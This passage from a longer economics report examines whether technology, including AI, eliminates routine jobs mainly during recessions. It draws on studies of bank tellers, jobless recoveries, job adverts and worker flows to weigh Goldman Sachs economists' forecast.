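Bessen attributes the survival of teller jobs to growth in bank branches and a change in tellers' work. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply a fall of about 7% in urban tellers, compared with 35% if the number of branches had stayed the same. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling financial services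 and dealing with small businesses, which machines could not do.

According to the economics blog econlife (2015), the number of tellers across the country rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000.

Cash machines may have contributed less to the growth in bank branches than Bessen argues. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, write that deregulation made the long expansion of branches possible through the bank mergers of the 1980s and 1990s. If banks would have opened most of those branches anyway, there would have been even more tellers without the machines, and the growth in branches hid that loss of jobs.

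Cash machines had made each branch cheaper to run, but the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000. Narayanan and colleagues attribute much of the decline to customers who bank on their phones. These customers seldom need a branch, and they move their money easily when another bank offers a better rate, so the branches that serve them earn less.

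Bank teller jobs have declined as branches have closed. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and job postings by almost two thirds. Postings don't measure hires directly, but a drop that large suggests that slower hiring contributed substantially to the decline, even if separations mattered more in most of Goldman's sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a page in its guide to occupations, reports 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. The bureau expects online banking to lead to more branch closures, and video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in the remaining branches.

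Estimates of the peak number of tellers vary. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives about 600,000 for 2010, up from just under 300,000 in 1970, while the Burning Glass figures imply fewer than 500,000. The two sources evidently count tellers differently, so combining them would exaggerate the decline.

Zhao names both cash machines and mobile banking as the technologies that disrupted tellers, and the estimated job loss depends heavily on which one is used. The five years from the mid-1990s would probably show little or no loss. Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, or about 12% every five years, which is still less than half of Goldman's average. Someone studying tellers in 2002 could reasonably have concluded that automation had not harmed them, but that conclusion would not have held for the next twenty years.

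The timing of the branch closures partly supports Briggs's argument about recessions. Closures overtook openings after the 2007–09 recession and jumped to more than 4,000 in 2020. However, they also outnumbered openings in every year of the long expansion in between.

### Occupations that experts expected to decline

Another way to test Goldman's sample is to look at occupations that people picked out before the damage was done. The Bureau of Labor Statistics study collected 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable to robots and AI, including truck drivers, fast food workers, translators, lawyers and cashiers. Together they made up about a fifth of US employment.

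Between 2008 and 2018 these occupations grew by 7.5%, slightly more than the 6.6% growth in total employment. The study classed ten of them as threatened mainly by robots and newer AI, and those grew by 13.9%. The other 17, which older computer technology had already affected, grew by only 2.7%, and 11 of them shrank.

The 25 occupations lost a quarter of their jobs in five years, but they were chosen because technology had already disrupted them. A group of 27 occupations that experts had expected technology to disrupt gained jobs over ten years. Goldman's 25% is an estimate for occupations that AI actually disrupts on the same scale. It shouldn't be used for every occupation with a high exposure score, because many of those may gain jobs, as the group of 27 did.

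The study gives several reasons why the warnings were premature. A job title covers many kinds of work, and AI may threaten only a small part of it. Lawyers, for instance, spent only about 4% of their billed hours reviewing documents, the one legal task that was easy to automate. Demand can also grow faster than machines replace people, as it did in warehouses when online shopping grew rapidly.

Where jobs did disappear, technology was not always the main cause. The number of computer programmers fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, but the Bureau's researchers attributed the decline they projected for the following decade mostly to companies moving the work abroad. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51%, and the researchers mainly blamed caller ID and "do not call" registries. Some of the job losses in Goldman's sample may also have had causes other than new technology.

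Employment is much harder to predict for a particular occupation than for the whole group. The Bureau had expected smaller declines than occurred, only 3% for programmers and 11% for telemarketers, but its forecast of 7.8% growth for the whole group was almost exactly right.

The employment figures for the 27 occupations end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so this comparison only tests predictions about an earlier generation of AI. The study's projections to 2029 also predate ChatGPT. They show the number of customer service representatives falling by only 2% over ten years, but Goldman now puts that occupation among those at highest risk.

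## Routine employment in the downturns of 2001 and 2008

Briggs looked at routine jobs as a whole as well as the 25 occupations. His main historical evidence about timing is a chart of the share of jobs that are routine. Lichtenberg quotes his summary that the share "has remained stable during expansions but declined sharply during downturns".

The chart can show when routine jobs disappeared, but it can't show why because it contains no measure of technology. Economists have argued about both the timing and the cause since 2012, and the cause is much harder to settle.

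### Recessions after productivity booms

Mericle and Mei linked AI job losses to recessions a year before Briggs did. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*, they argued that companies restructure most in recessions that follow productivity booms, when companies may have hired too many people. They expected productivity growth, helped by AI, to provide most of US economic growth in the coming years. By their reasoning, the next recession could be especially bad for jobs.

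Their example was the jobless recovery after the dot-com bust of 2001. Productivity growth stayed high despite a weak labor market, and output recovered before employment did. But output per worker has to rise when output grows and employment doesn't, whatever the reason firms aren't hiring, so high productivity growth in a jobless recovery is weak evidence that firms were automating.

### The academic source of the pattern

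The best-known study of the pattern is *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012), by the economists Jaimovich and Siu, who revised it in 2018 with data up to 2017. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, starting in July 1967. They sorted workers into the usual broad occupational groups, combined mental and manual routine jobs, and divided employment in each group by the number of people aged 16 and over.

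Measured this way, routine employment was roughly constant until the late 1980s. It fell by about 25% between its peak in 1990 and the end of 2017, a loss of eight routine jobs for every 100 adults. Employment in non-routine jobs, both mental and manual, grew over the long run.

Jaimovich and Siu calculated that 88% of the fall in routine employment occurred during the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, or within six months before or after them. These periods add up to about 70 months, or a fifth of the time since 1990.

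The 88% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an occupation loses 10% of its jobs in a recession and regains half of them in the expansion, its net loss is 5%, so the recession loss is 200% of the net loss. Any occupation that loses jobs in recessions and declines slowly over the long run will have a high figure.

The lack of a rebound is more informative than the concentration of losses in routine jobs, which also accounted for nearly all the losses in the recessions that ended in 1970 and 1975. In the recession that ended in 1982, routine job losses exceeded the economy's net loss because non-routine employment grew. Routine employment began to recover within seven months of the end of each of these recessions, but after 1990 it stopped recovering.

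Jaimovich and Siu's result does not depend much on how they define routine work. They found similar steps when they used a score for how routine an occupation's tasks are, when they left out construction jobs, and when they plotted mental and manual jobs separately.

### What recoveries would have looked like

Total employment has also taken longer to recover from recessions since 1990. It kept falling for an average of 21 months after the three recessions between 1990 and 2009 ended, compared with four months after earlier recessions. Output recovered almost as fast as before, regaining half its loss in an average of nine months, compared with seven previously.

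Jaimovich and Siu tested whether routine jobs could account for this change. For each of the three recessions, they kept non-routine employment at its actual level. They replaced routine employment after the recession with its average path after the three earlier recessions, in which it turned upward after five months. They scaled that path to match the size of the initial fall, then added routine and non-routine employment together.

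| Recession ending in | Months until total employment stopped falling | With an old-style routine recovery | Months until it regained its level at the recession's end | With an old-style routine recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 | 5 | 31 | within 10 |
| 2001 | 23 | 5 | 55 | within 10 |
| 2009 | 23 | 7 | 76 | 18 |

If routine jobs had recovered as they did after earlier recessions, none of the three recoveries would have been jobless. Restoring the earlier pattern only in non-routine jobs would not have produced a clear recovery in total employment.

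Individual states showed the same pattern. Jaimovich and Siu identified 35 states that had a recession around 2009. In the median state, employment kept falling for two years afterwards, by an amount equal to a quarter of the jobs lost in the recession. If routine jobs had recovered as they did after 1982, the median state would have regained 128% of its losses.

These arithmetic exercises show that the missing jobs were in routine occupations, but the result would be the same whether imports, weak demand or anything else had stopped firms from rehiring routine workers. They also leave out any effect on non-routine employment, although rehired factory workers spend money that helps to employ waiters and nurses.

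### 2001 and 2008 compared

The 2001 recession lasted eight months, and the one that began in December 2007 lasted 18. The table uses Jaimovich and Siu's figures, which are all relative to population.

| | 2001 | 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in routine employment in the two years around the recession's end | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Further fall after the recession's end | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Routine jobs as a share of all jobs lost | 91% | 94% |
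| Months until total employment stopped falling | 23 | 23 |
| Months until output regained half its loss | 3 | 15 |

The first two rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

The 2008 recession destroyed far more routine jobs than the 2001 recession, but it was also far deeper. Unemployment rose by about 2 percentage points in the 2001 downturn and 5 in the 2008 one. For each point of that rise, routine employment fell by about 3% in 2001 and a little over 2% in 2008. This fits Mericle and Mei's claim, since the 2001 recession followed the productivity boom of the late 1990s, while the 2008 recession came after productivity growth had slowed. But with only two recessions to compare, the difference could easily be chance, and routine jobs can disappear on a huge scale without a boom beforehand, as they did in 2008.

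After the 2001 recession, output regained half its loss in three months, but employment kept falling for nearly two years. Weak demand is a poor explanation for such a long delay. After 2009, output itself recovered slowly, so weak demand could explain why firms didn't hire. The jobless recovery after 2001 is therefore better evidence of a lasting change in how many routine workers firms needed.

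Routine mental and routine manual jobs both fell in steps. Jaimovich and Siu charted them separately but gave percentages only for the two combined. Among workers whose education ended with high school, who more often do manual work, routine employment fell by 4.0% in the 2001 recession and 13.2% in the 2008 recession. Routine employment as a whole fell by 11.8% in the 2008 recession. Manual workers therefore probably did somewhat worse than office workers in 2008, though education is a crude guide to the kind of work people do.

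The two recessions began in different industries. In 2001 businesses cut investment, especially in technology, and manufacturing suffered most. The 2008 recession began with housing and banking, so construction workers lost their jobs along with factory workers. It also reached further into non-routine work, where employment fell by 1.1% in the ten months before the recession ended and by another 1.8% in the 16 months after. Even so, the gap between routine and other jobs widened. The St. Louis Fed's *Job Polarization Leaves Middle-Skilled Workers Out in the Cold* cites David Autor's observation that the recession reinforced job polarization.

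*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) reports that US investment in software and information-processing equipment peaked at nearly 4.5% of GDP in 2000, then fell steeply in the dot-com bust and the 2001 recession. Firms were cutting technology spending at the same time as routine workers, which complicates the idea that they automate when business weakens. They may have used the recession to dismiss people whose work could already be done by computers bought in the 1990s, but in that case the automation came before the layoffs.

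### The early 1980s, 1990–91 and 2020

Routine employment followed a similar pattern in the 1990–91 recession as in the next two, but the drop was smaller. It fell by 3.5% from its peak to the end of the recession and by another 1.8% in the next two years. It then rebounded slightly and stayed almost flat until 2001. Total employment relative to population did not return to its earlier level until 1996. Lichtenberg does not list this recession among the drops in Briggs's chart, perhaps because its drop is the smallest.

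The early 1980s fit less well. In Briggs's chart, the routine share drops and does not recover. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine employment recovered after 1982 and date the start of its lasting decline to around 1990. The findings may differ because they use different measures.

The 2020 recession was unusual because lockdowns caused it and it lasted only two months. Deming and colleagues found that employment fell rapidly in food service and in personal care, which includes barbers and fitness instructors, and had only partly recovered by 2024. These non-routine manual jobs had suffered little in earlier recessions and are not the kind that computers threaten, but they involve the personal contact through which Covid-19 spread.

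The mix of occupations changed a great deal around 2020. Deming and colleagues measure such change as "churn", the total size of the rises and falls in each occupational group's share of employment over a period. Churn was lower from 2010 to 2019 than in almost every decade since the 1880s, but from 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, so much of the change must have come after 2019. Deming and colleagues could not tell whether it would last. Remote work, online shopping and higher wages for low-paid workers all spread during the pandemic, so 2020 is weak evidence of how firms use an ordinary recession to automate.

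### Shares and counts

Whether routine jobs disappear only in recessions depends partly on whether economists measure them relative to the population or to total employment. For example, if routine jobs fall in a recession and then grow in line with the population while other jobs grow faster, the number of routine jobs per person stays level after the recession, but their share of employment keeps falling.

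| | Before | After a recession | After an expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Routine workers | 300 | 280 | 308 |
| Other workers | 300 | 300 | 352 |
| Routine share of adults | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Routine share of workers | 50% | 48.3% | 46.7% |

The number of routine workers falls in the recession and then rises above its earlier level. Their share of adults falls in the recession and then stays level, like the steps in Briggs's chart. Their share of workers falls by about as much in the expansion as in the recession.

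In the United States, the population aged 16 and over grew by about a third between 1990 and 2017, while routine employment per adult fell by about a quarter, so the number of people in routine jobs was about the same in 2017 as in 1990. When Jaimovich and Siu describe these occupations as disappearing, they mean that employment in them fell relative to population.

Routine employment per adult counts retired people among adults, so an aging population lowers it even if firms automate nothing. Aging is too gradual to explain sudden drops, but it may help explain why the measure did not rise again in the long expansion after 2009.

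Deming and colleagues prefer shares of total employment, because the size and make-up of the workforce change over time. The routine share also fell, from 56% in 1982 to 42% in 2017 by Jaimovich and Siu's count. But it had been falling since at least 1967, in good years as well as bad, because non-routine jobs were growing. On this measure, the decline looks more continuous than stepwise, though it was faster in some periods.

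Lichtenberg's description of Briggs's chart doesn't quite fit routine jobs as a share of either population or total employment. A share that holds steady in expansions suggests that Briggs divided by population, as does the drop in 2020, when service workers lost so many jobs that the routine share of the remaining workers could have held up. But a share that never recovered from the early 1980s suggests that he divided by total employment. If he used population, the chart doesn't show that routine jobs did worse than other jobs, and the evidence for that comes from Jaimovich and Siu's comparison with non-routine jobs.

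### Factories and building sites

Factories and construction firms employ many routine workers, and they lay people off in every recession because customers put off buying cars and houses. After the 2007–09 recession, routine jobs made up 68% of manufacturing jobs, compared with 44% of all jobs. The stepwise decline in routine employment might therefore only reflect booms and slumps in a few industries.

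Manufacturing and construction accounted for an average of 82% of the jobs lost in the three recessions that ended between 1970 and 1982, compared with 50% in the three that ended between 1991 and 2009. From 1990 to 2017, manufacturing accounted for 37% of the decline in routine employment and construction for 6%. Outside manufacturing, routine employment per adult still fell by about 20%.

Jaimovich and Siu also repeated their test of recoveries for manufacturing alone. If factory employment had recovered as it did after earlier recessions, total employment would have regained its end-of-recession level after 23 months in the 1990s instead of 31. After 2001 and 2009, it would still have been below that level two years later. Assuming a similar recovery in construction made almost no difference. These results are good evidence against the claim that cyclical industries alone explain the pattern,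 although those industries clearly made the drops in employment steeper.

Foote and Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, found that recessions hit workers at all skill levels simultaneously, and that even highly skilled workers suffered, particularly in the last two downturns they studied. Jaimovich and Siu, however, found little or no fall in non-routine employment in most recessions. Both findings can be right because employment can drop below its trend without falling outright. If a group of occupations normally grows by 2% a year but doesn't grow during a year of recession, it has as many jobs as before but 2% fewer than its trend would predict.

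This matters for Briggs because a steady decline plus an ordinary business cycle can also make routine employment fall in steps. Suppose technology eliminates 1% of routine jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1% a year during a six-year expansion and removes 6% in a one-year recession.

| | Effect of technology | Effect of the business cycle | Change in routine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
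| Each year of the expansion | −1% | +1% | 0% |
| The recession year | −1% | −6% | −7% |

Employment in the example stays level for six years and then falls by 7%. The whole loss occurs in the recession, even though technology eliminates the same share of jobs each year. The example can also reproduce the change around 1990. If technology eliminated no jobs before then, the same business cycle would have produced a fall followed by a full recovery.

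The historical pattern is therefore compatible with two accounts. In one, firms wait for a recession to automate or to cut jobs that technology has made unnecessary, as Briggs believes. In the other, technology steadily reduces the need for routine workers, but strong demand hides this until a recession comes. AI's effects would be easier to see in a downturn under both accounts, but a downturn would speed them up only under the first. Total employment in routine jobs cannot distinguish between the two, so the evidence has to come from what individual firms and workers did.

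### Imports from China

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just after the recession ended, and its exports to the United States grew rapidly in the following years. American factories that made furniture, clothing and electronics lost business to Chinese ones. Assembly workers and machine operators in the American factories held routine jobs, so some of the routine jobs that did not return after 2001 had probably moved abroad.

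Jaimovich and Siu did not test the effect of trade directly, but their figures suggest it could explain only part of the decline in routine employment. Imports compete mainly with manufacturers, and manufacturing accounted for 37% of the decline from 1990 to 2017. The first drop also came in 1990–91, a decade before China joined the World Trade Organization.

The limit is approximate. When a factory closes, nearby shops and trucking firms lose customers, and some of their workers hold routine jobs too. The 37% is also an average over 27 years, and manufacturing's share was probably higher around 2001, when factories did worse than most employers.

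The decline in office jobs is harder to blame on Chinese goods, because imported goods do not replace clerical work. Deming and colleagues report that secretaries, administrative assistants, typists and proofreaders fell from 5.8% of all US jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024, while billing, financial and information-processing clerks fell from 2% to 1.1%. Companies did move some office work abroad, and the St. Louis Fed names offshoring alongside automation as a cause of the decline in routine jobs.

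Because of trade, the 2001 drop in routine employment is a less reliable guide to AI's effects than its size suggests, especially for manual jobs. Firms that closed factories because of cheaper imports were not responding to new technology, so their layoffs are not evidence of what firms would do with AI. The history of office jobs is more relevant, because trade in goods affected those jobs less and language models can do more office work than factory work.

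### Other rich countries

Other rich countries adopted computers too, and their middle-paid jobs also declined. If technology caused jobless recoveries in the US, it should have caused them elsewhere. Graetz and Michaels (2017) tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* using 71 recessions in 17 countries, including the US, between 1970 and 2011. They compared recoveries before and after 1985 and looked separately at 28 industries.

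Before 1986, total hours worked grew about 2 percentage points more slowly in the year after a recession than in a normal year of expansion. Afterwards the gap was about 0.3 points larger, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while output growth slowed by an extra 1.1 points. Recoveries had become weaker, but hiring had not become unusually weak relative to output growth.

The economists then scored each industry on how routine its work was. Finance, retail and several manufacturing industries scored high. They compared industries one standard deviation apart, a typical difference between an industry and the average. In the United States, employment in the more routine industry grew about 2 points more slowly in the first year of a recovery than the pre-1986 pattern would predict. Across all 17 countries, the difference was 0.2 to 0.3 points and not statistically significant. The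 economists also found no sign of worse recoveries in industries where industrial robots could take over more of the work. In industries that used a lot of computing and communications equipment, however, employment grew somewhat more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries.

Graetz and Michaels confirmed the American pattern and found that it was unusual. They suggest that American companies may have adopted technology differently from companies elsewhere, or that US policies and institutions may be responsible. One study they cite attributes slow job growth in recoveries to longer unemployment benefits. According to another, the decline of unions made it easier to replace workers in recessions.

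Jaimovich and Siu replied with data from 14 Western European countries. They divided each country's employment gain in the first year of recovery by its loss in the recession. Before 1990, the gain averaged 1.44 times the loss. After 1990, employment kept falling during that first year, by an average of 0.73 times the loss. The ratio for output hardly changed, going from 1.61 to 1.51. They also cite a study that found a link between polarization and jobless recoveries in Japan, and another, of 16 countries, that found job recoveries had slowed, but by less than in the US.

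Dividing by the loss is sensible because a country that loses more jobs has more to regain. But the ratio can be extreme when the loss is tiny. A country where employment fell by 0.1% and then rose by 0.5% would score 5. A few mild recessions could therefore strongly affect the averages.

Graetz and Michaels's test has a different weakness, which is that it compares industries, while much of the decline in routine work happens within industries, as when a bank replaces clerks with analysts. Their long-run results suggest that the measure misses some of this. Outside the US, routine industries did not grow more slowly than others after 1985, even over two decades, although routine occupations were declining in many of these countries. A measure that doesn't detect the long decline is unlikely to show when it happened. They also looked at workers with a middle level of education, whose jobs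 are more often routine, and found no worsening in recoveries for them, but education is also an indirect measure of routine work.

Jaimovich and Siu concluded that the international evidence was unsettled. This leaves a gap in Goldman's argument, because Briggs's forecast covers the US and other developed economies, but his chart of routine jobs covers only the US. If the pattern depends on weak unions or on how American managers use technology, it may well recur in the next US recession but would be a poor guide to what happens in Germany or Japan.

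Graetz and Michaels also found that firms' use of computing and communications capital rose and fell with the economy, like their use of other capital, and that this pattern had not changed since 1985. As in 2001, there is no sign that firms rushed to install computers when business was bad.

### Routine jobs since polarization ended

Job polarization was strongest between 2000 and 2010, the decade that included both recessions. Deming and colleagues divided occupations into three groups by pay and found large gains in low- and high-paid jobs and losses in middle-paid jobs. The pattern was much weaker from 2010 to 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the low- and middle-paid groups' shares of employment each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the high-paid group's share rose by slightly more than 4. Deming and colleagues conclude that polarization has ended and a general shift towards skilled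 work has replaced it.

Polarization ended because low-paid service jobs stopped growing, and routine jobs did not benefit. This makes the old pattern less useful for predicting where workers who lose their jobs would go. In the 2000s, someone who lost a middle-paid factory job could often find lower-paid work in a restaurant or as a care aide. Except for healthcare support, those service occupations are now about as large as they were 20 years ago, and they may not absorb as many people in the next recession.

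The two kinds of routine work have also diverged. Blue-collar jobs fell from about 40% of employment in 1960 to 20% in 2010 and have stayed near that level since. The decline in office and administrative jobs sped up. Their share of employment fell by 12% between 2002 and 2012, a decade that included the 2007–09 recession, and by 22% between 2012 and 2022, when the only recession was the short one in 2020. Some of the second fall may have come during the pandemic, but the figures are still evidence against the idea that expansions protect office jobs.

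Retail sales jobs, which count as routine mental work, are a clearer exception to Briggs's rule. Their share of employment stayed around 7.5% from 2003 to 2013, through the worst recession in decades. It then fell to 5.7% by 2023, and the decline began before the pandemic, while the economy was growing. From 2013 to 2023, the US gained more than 19 million jobs overall but lost 850,000 in retail sales.

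Deming and colleagues think technology was the likely cause. Online retailers had been using AI since at least the mid-2010s to recommend products, set prices and decide what to keep in each warehouse, and they took business from ordinary stores. The same change created other routine jobs, as the number of people stocking shelves and filling orders rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million. Although retail is only one case and online shopping would have hurt stores even without AI, AI may have helped to eliminate routine jobs there on a large scale, and the losses began without a recession.

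## Why routine jobs go in recessions: evidence from job adverts and worker records

Briggs's argument works only if firms have a reason to put off automating until a recession. Economists have suggested several reasons. If these are right, the effects should be visible in what firms ask of new staff and in what happens to the workers they lay off.

### How a slump could speed up automation

One reason is that disruption costs less when business is slow. Suppose a company has ten billing clerks and could buy software that would let six do the work, saving the pay of four clerks, say $200,000 a year. Installing it would delay invoices for three months. That delay would cost the company $300,000 in lost business in a boom, but $50,000 in a slump, when it has fewer orders to lose.

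Waiting for a slump saves this company $250,000 in disruption but costs it $200,000 for every year it waits, so waiting pays only if the slump comes within 15 months. Expansions often last many years, and nobody knows when they will end, so cheaper disruption alone can't explain long delays. The saving also matters less for software that an office can adopt without interrupting its work.

Pressure on profits is a better explanation for long delays. Dismissing people means paying severance and losing goodwill, and managers of a profitable company can avoid it. When sales fall, they have to cut costs somewhere, and clerks whose work software could do are an obvious place to start. Mericle and Mei make this kind of argument when they discuss companies restructuring in recessions.

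When orders return, the company hires someone to run the billing system and settle disputes with customers, while the four clerks look for jobs elsewhere. Because the company now hires for different work, the clerks' jobs are lost permanently, unlike the routine jobs lost in recessions before 1990.

Routine jobs could disappear in a recession even if no manager decided to automate. The recession might bankrupt companies that still depend on clerks, and competitors with better software might take their customers. Economists call this Schumpeterian cleansing, after Joseph Schumpeter, who proposed the theory in 1939.

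### What employers asked for after 2007

The best evidence on rehiring comes from job adverts. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) uses them to compare what employers wanted before and after the 2007–09 recession. "Routine-biased" technology replaces workers in some routine tasks and makes more skilled workers more productive.

According to Econ Focus (2018), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Hershbein and Kahn's sample contained about 100 million job adverts, or nearly all of those posted online in the United States in 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. Hershbein and Kahn checked whether each advert listed requirements for education, experience, cognitive skills or computer skills. All four requirements were more common after the recession.

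That rise might have happened without the recession, so the two economists compared metropolitan areas where the recession hurt employment more with areas where it hurt employment less. This comparison removes the effect of any trend that affected all areas equally, such as cheaper computers. In the hard-hit areas, adverts became about 5 percentage points, or 16%, more likely to include education and experience requirements.

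The comparison is good evidence that the recession sped up the effects of technology rather than only revealing them. The same technology was available in hard-hit and milder-hit areas, so if the recession had only revealed its effects, the two should have had similar requirements once their economies recovered. But the gap was still there at the end of 2015, after other measures of the local job market had returned to normal.

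Firms in harder-hit areas also increased their spending on information technology more than firms elsewhere, and firms that spent more on it raised their skill requirements more. These are only correlations, but they connect the change in hiring to technology.

Hershbein and Kahn compared areas with one another over several years, so their result need not conflict with the fall in US technology spending after 2000 or with Graetz and Michaels's finding that firms don't rush to install computers in bad times. Investment could have fallen everywhere during the recession and then recovered most strongly in the areas that suffered most. Hershbein and Kahn's sample also has no adverts from 2008 or 2009, so it can't show what firms did during the recession itself, and the automation may have come in the recovery.

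Econ Focus reports that Hershbein and Kahn favor Schumpeterian cleansing as the explanation but do not commit to it. However, skill requirements and investment also rose together within individual firms, which suggests that surviving companies changed how they worked.

Requirements rose mostly in routine mental jobs, such as receptionist work. Pay in these jobs and their share of employment also rose, while the share of routine manual jobs fell. That complicates the comparison with AI, because in this study the recession changed office jobs more than it eliminated them. The number of clerks could still have fallen nationally, because the study measures only differences between areas. Clerks without the new skills may also have lost out even where the number of jobs did not fall.

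An employer that sent its simplest clerical work abroad would also ask more of the clerks who remained. In an early version of their paper, Hershbein and Kahn defined routine-biased change to include overseas labor as well as machines. The link with computer investment suggests that technology mattered, but it doesn't rule out offshoring.

Hershbein and Kahn, quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, argue that adjustment is especially hard for workers when changes are concentrated in recessions, because many people's skills lose value at once. If the changes came gradually, far fewer people would need retraining at any one time.

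### Plentiful applicants

Employers may also ask for more in a slump because they have more applicants to choose from. A company with 200 applicants for a receptionist's job can shorten the list by demanding a degree, even if the job hasn't changed. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), in *Upskilling*, found evidence of this in another large collection of online adverts. Education and experience requirements rose most in the states and occupations where the supply of available workers grew most. The pattern held when the economists compared adverts from the same firm for the same job title, so a change in which firms were hiring can't explain it.

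A weak local economy produces more job seekers and also puts more pressure on firms to restructure. To separate the two, Modestino and colleagues used a rise in job seekers that had another cause, the withdrawal of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which brought many veterans home to look for work. According to Equitable Growth's *The U.S. job skills mismatch and up-skilling*, job requirements rose more in the occupations where veterans were more likely to work. Restructuring is a poor explanation for the larger rise, because the withdrawals had nothing to do with firms' technology.

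In a 2015 version of the paper, Modestino and colleagues estimated that the growing number of job seekers explained roughly 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. Restructuring could explain much of the rest, but the estimate is not evidence that it did, since other causes could also have contributed.

The two explanations differ most in their predictions for the recovery. Employers who were only being choosy should relax their demands once applicants become scarce, whereas firms that have bought new systems still need people who can use them. Modestino and colleagues found that degree requirements rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, then fell somewhat as the job market improved. But much of the increase lasted. The share of online adverts asking for a bachelor's degree was 23% in 2007 and 37% in 2019, when unemployment was lower than before the recession.

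Changes in pay and investment are also evidence of restructuring. An employer with a longer list of applicants has no new reason to buy computers and can usually offer lower wages. Hershbein and Kahn found more investment, and relative wage growth in the routine mental jobs where requirements rose most. In an earlier version of their paper, they judged opportunistic hiring unlikely to explain their results. The evidence from veterans shows that some employers did take advantage of the slump, so both explanations are probably partly right. Opportunistic hiring explains a substantial part of the early rise in requirements, and restructuring better explains the part that lasted.

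### Exits and entries

Adverts show whom firms wanted to hire, but not whom they dismissed. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) studies both by following individuals in the Current Population Survey from 1976 to 2012. The survey covers each household for four months in a row, then for another four after an eight-month break. The economists could match about 70% of households from one month to the next.

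They put everyone aged 16 to 75 into one of ten groups. Four were for people employed in each kind of work (routine or non-routine, mental or manual), and four were for unemployed people who had last worked in each kind. The other two were for unemployed people with no recorded occupation and for people outside the labor force, who were neither working nor looking for work. The economists then calculated how many people in each group moved to each other group by the following month. For routine jobs, the calculation comes down to this:

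routine workers next month = routine workers now − leavers + entrants

Routine employment fell by about a quarter, from a peak of 36.1% of the population before 1980 to 27.0% at the end of 2012. To see which flows were responsible, Cortes and colleagues recalculated the whole period with one set of flow rates held at its level before the decline began, while the others changed as they actually had. If routine employment fell by less in the recalculation, the actual change in those rates accounted for the difference.

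| Rates fixed at their earlier level | Share of the decline avoided by early 2007 | Share avoided by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labor force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs to outside the labor force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

By 2012, the drop in people entering routine jobs accounted for nearly all of the decline that these three flows could explain. Changes in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed, the closest match to layoffs, had essentially no effect. The three flows leave about a third of the decline unexplained. Direct moves between occupations may explain some of the remainder, but the survey measured them badly before 1994 and this calculation excludes their effect.

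The chance of getting back into routine work fell especially far. In the late 1970s, about 23% of unemployed routine manual workers found another routine manual job each month. Between mid-2009 and the end of 2012, 14% did. The rate for routine mental workers fell from 16% in the expansion of the 1980s to 8%. Rates for non-routine workers fell by about 3 percentage points, according to Cortes and colleagues' summary for the economics site VoxEU. Jobs were scarce for everyone after 2009, so the difference between the groups is better evidence of falling demand for routine work than the size of the drop for routine workers.

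The likelihood of moving into a routine job fell most among people aged 16 to 34, and this was the largest single contribution to the overall decline. Aging, rising education and other demographic changes explain at most 30% of the fall in routine manual employment and less than 10% of the fall in routine mental employment.

The pattern was similar in Switzerland, so it is less likely to depend on American management or labor law. In *Routine job dynamics in the Swiss labor market*, Gschwendt found that fewer people entering routine jobs accounted for almost all of the decline in routine employment there between 1992 and 2018.

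Cortes and colleagues also conclude that recessions are too short to drive the long-run decline in routine jobs and that what happens in expansions matters more. This is surprising because two of them, Jaimovich and Siu, had found that most of the decline occurred in and around recessions.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a recession eliminates 7% of routine jobs. If firms refill them all in the expansion, there is no lasting loss. If they refill none, the whole 7% is lost permanently, and a chart of routine employment shows a step down during the recession. Layoffs are the same in both cases, so whether the jobs come back depends on hiring in the recovery.

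The steps in Briggs's chart could therefore appear even if firms dismiss no more routine workers in recessions than they used to. The worker records are consistent with firms rehiring for different work, but provide little evidence that technology has made firms lay off more people.

### Why Goldman found more exits

Briggs concluded nearly the opposite. Separations mattered more than hiring in most of his 25 disrupted occupations, and Zhao reports that Goldman's models of the whole economy and of individual industries gave the same result. The two studies measured different things, which could explain much of the disagreement.

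A typist who becomes a receptionist has left her occupation, so Briggs would probably count her move as a separation. Cortes and colleagues classify both jobs as routine mental work, so they would not count it as a move. Many exits from Goldman's 25 occupations could therefore go uncounted in the worker records.

The 25 occupations also shrank much faster, by nearly 6% a year. Routine employment took more than 30 years to fall by a quarter relative to population, or less than 1% a year. A firm can reduce a group of workers by 1% a year by leaving a few vacancies unfilled, but a firm that shuts its telephone switchboard has to transfer or dismiss the operators.

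Goldman also measured what happened in the five years after each technological shock, while Cortes and colleagues compared whole expansions and recessions with earlier ones. If typists lost their jobs in one decade and photo processors in another, each set of losses would raise the separation rate in Goldman's sample but have little effect on an average for all routine workers.

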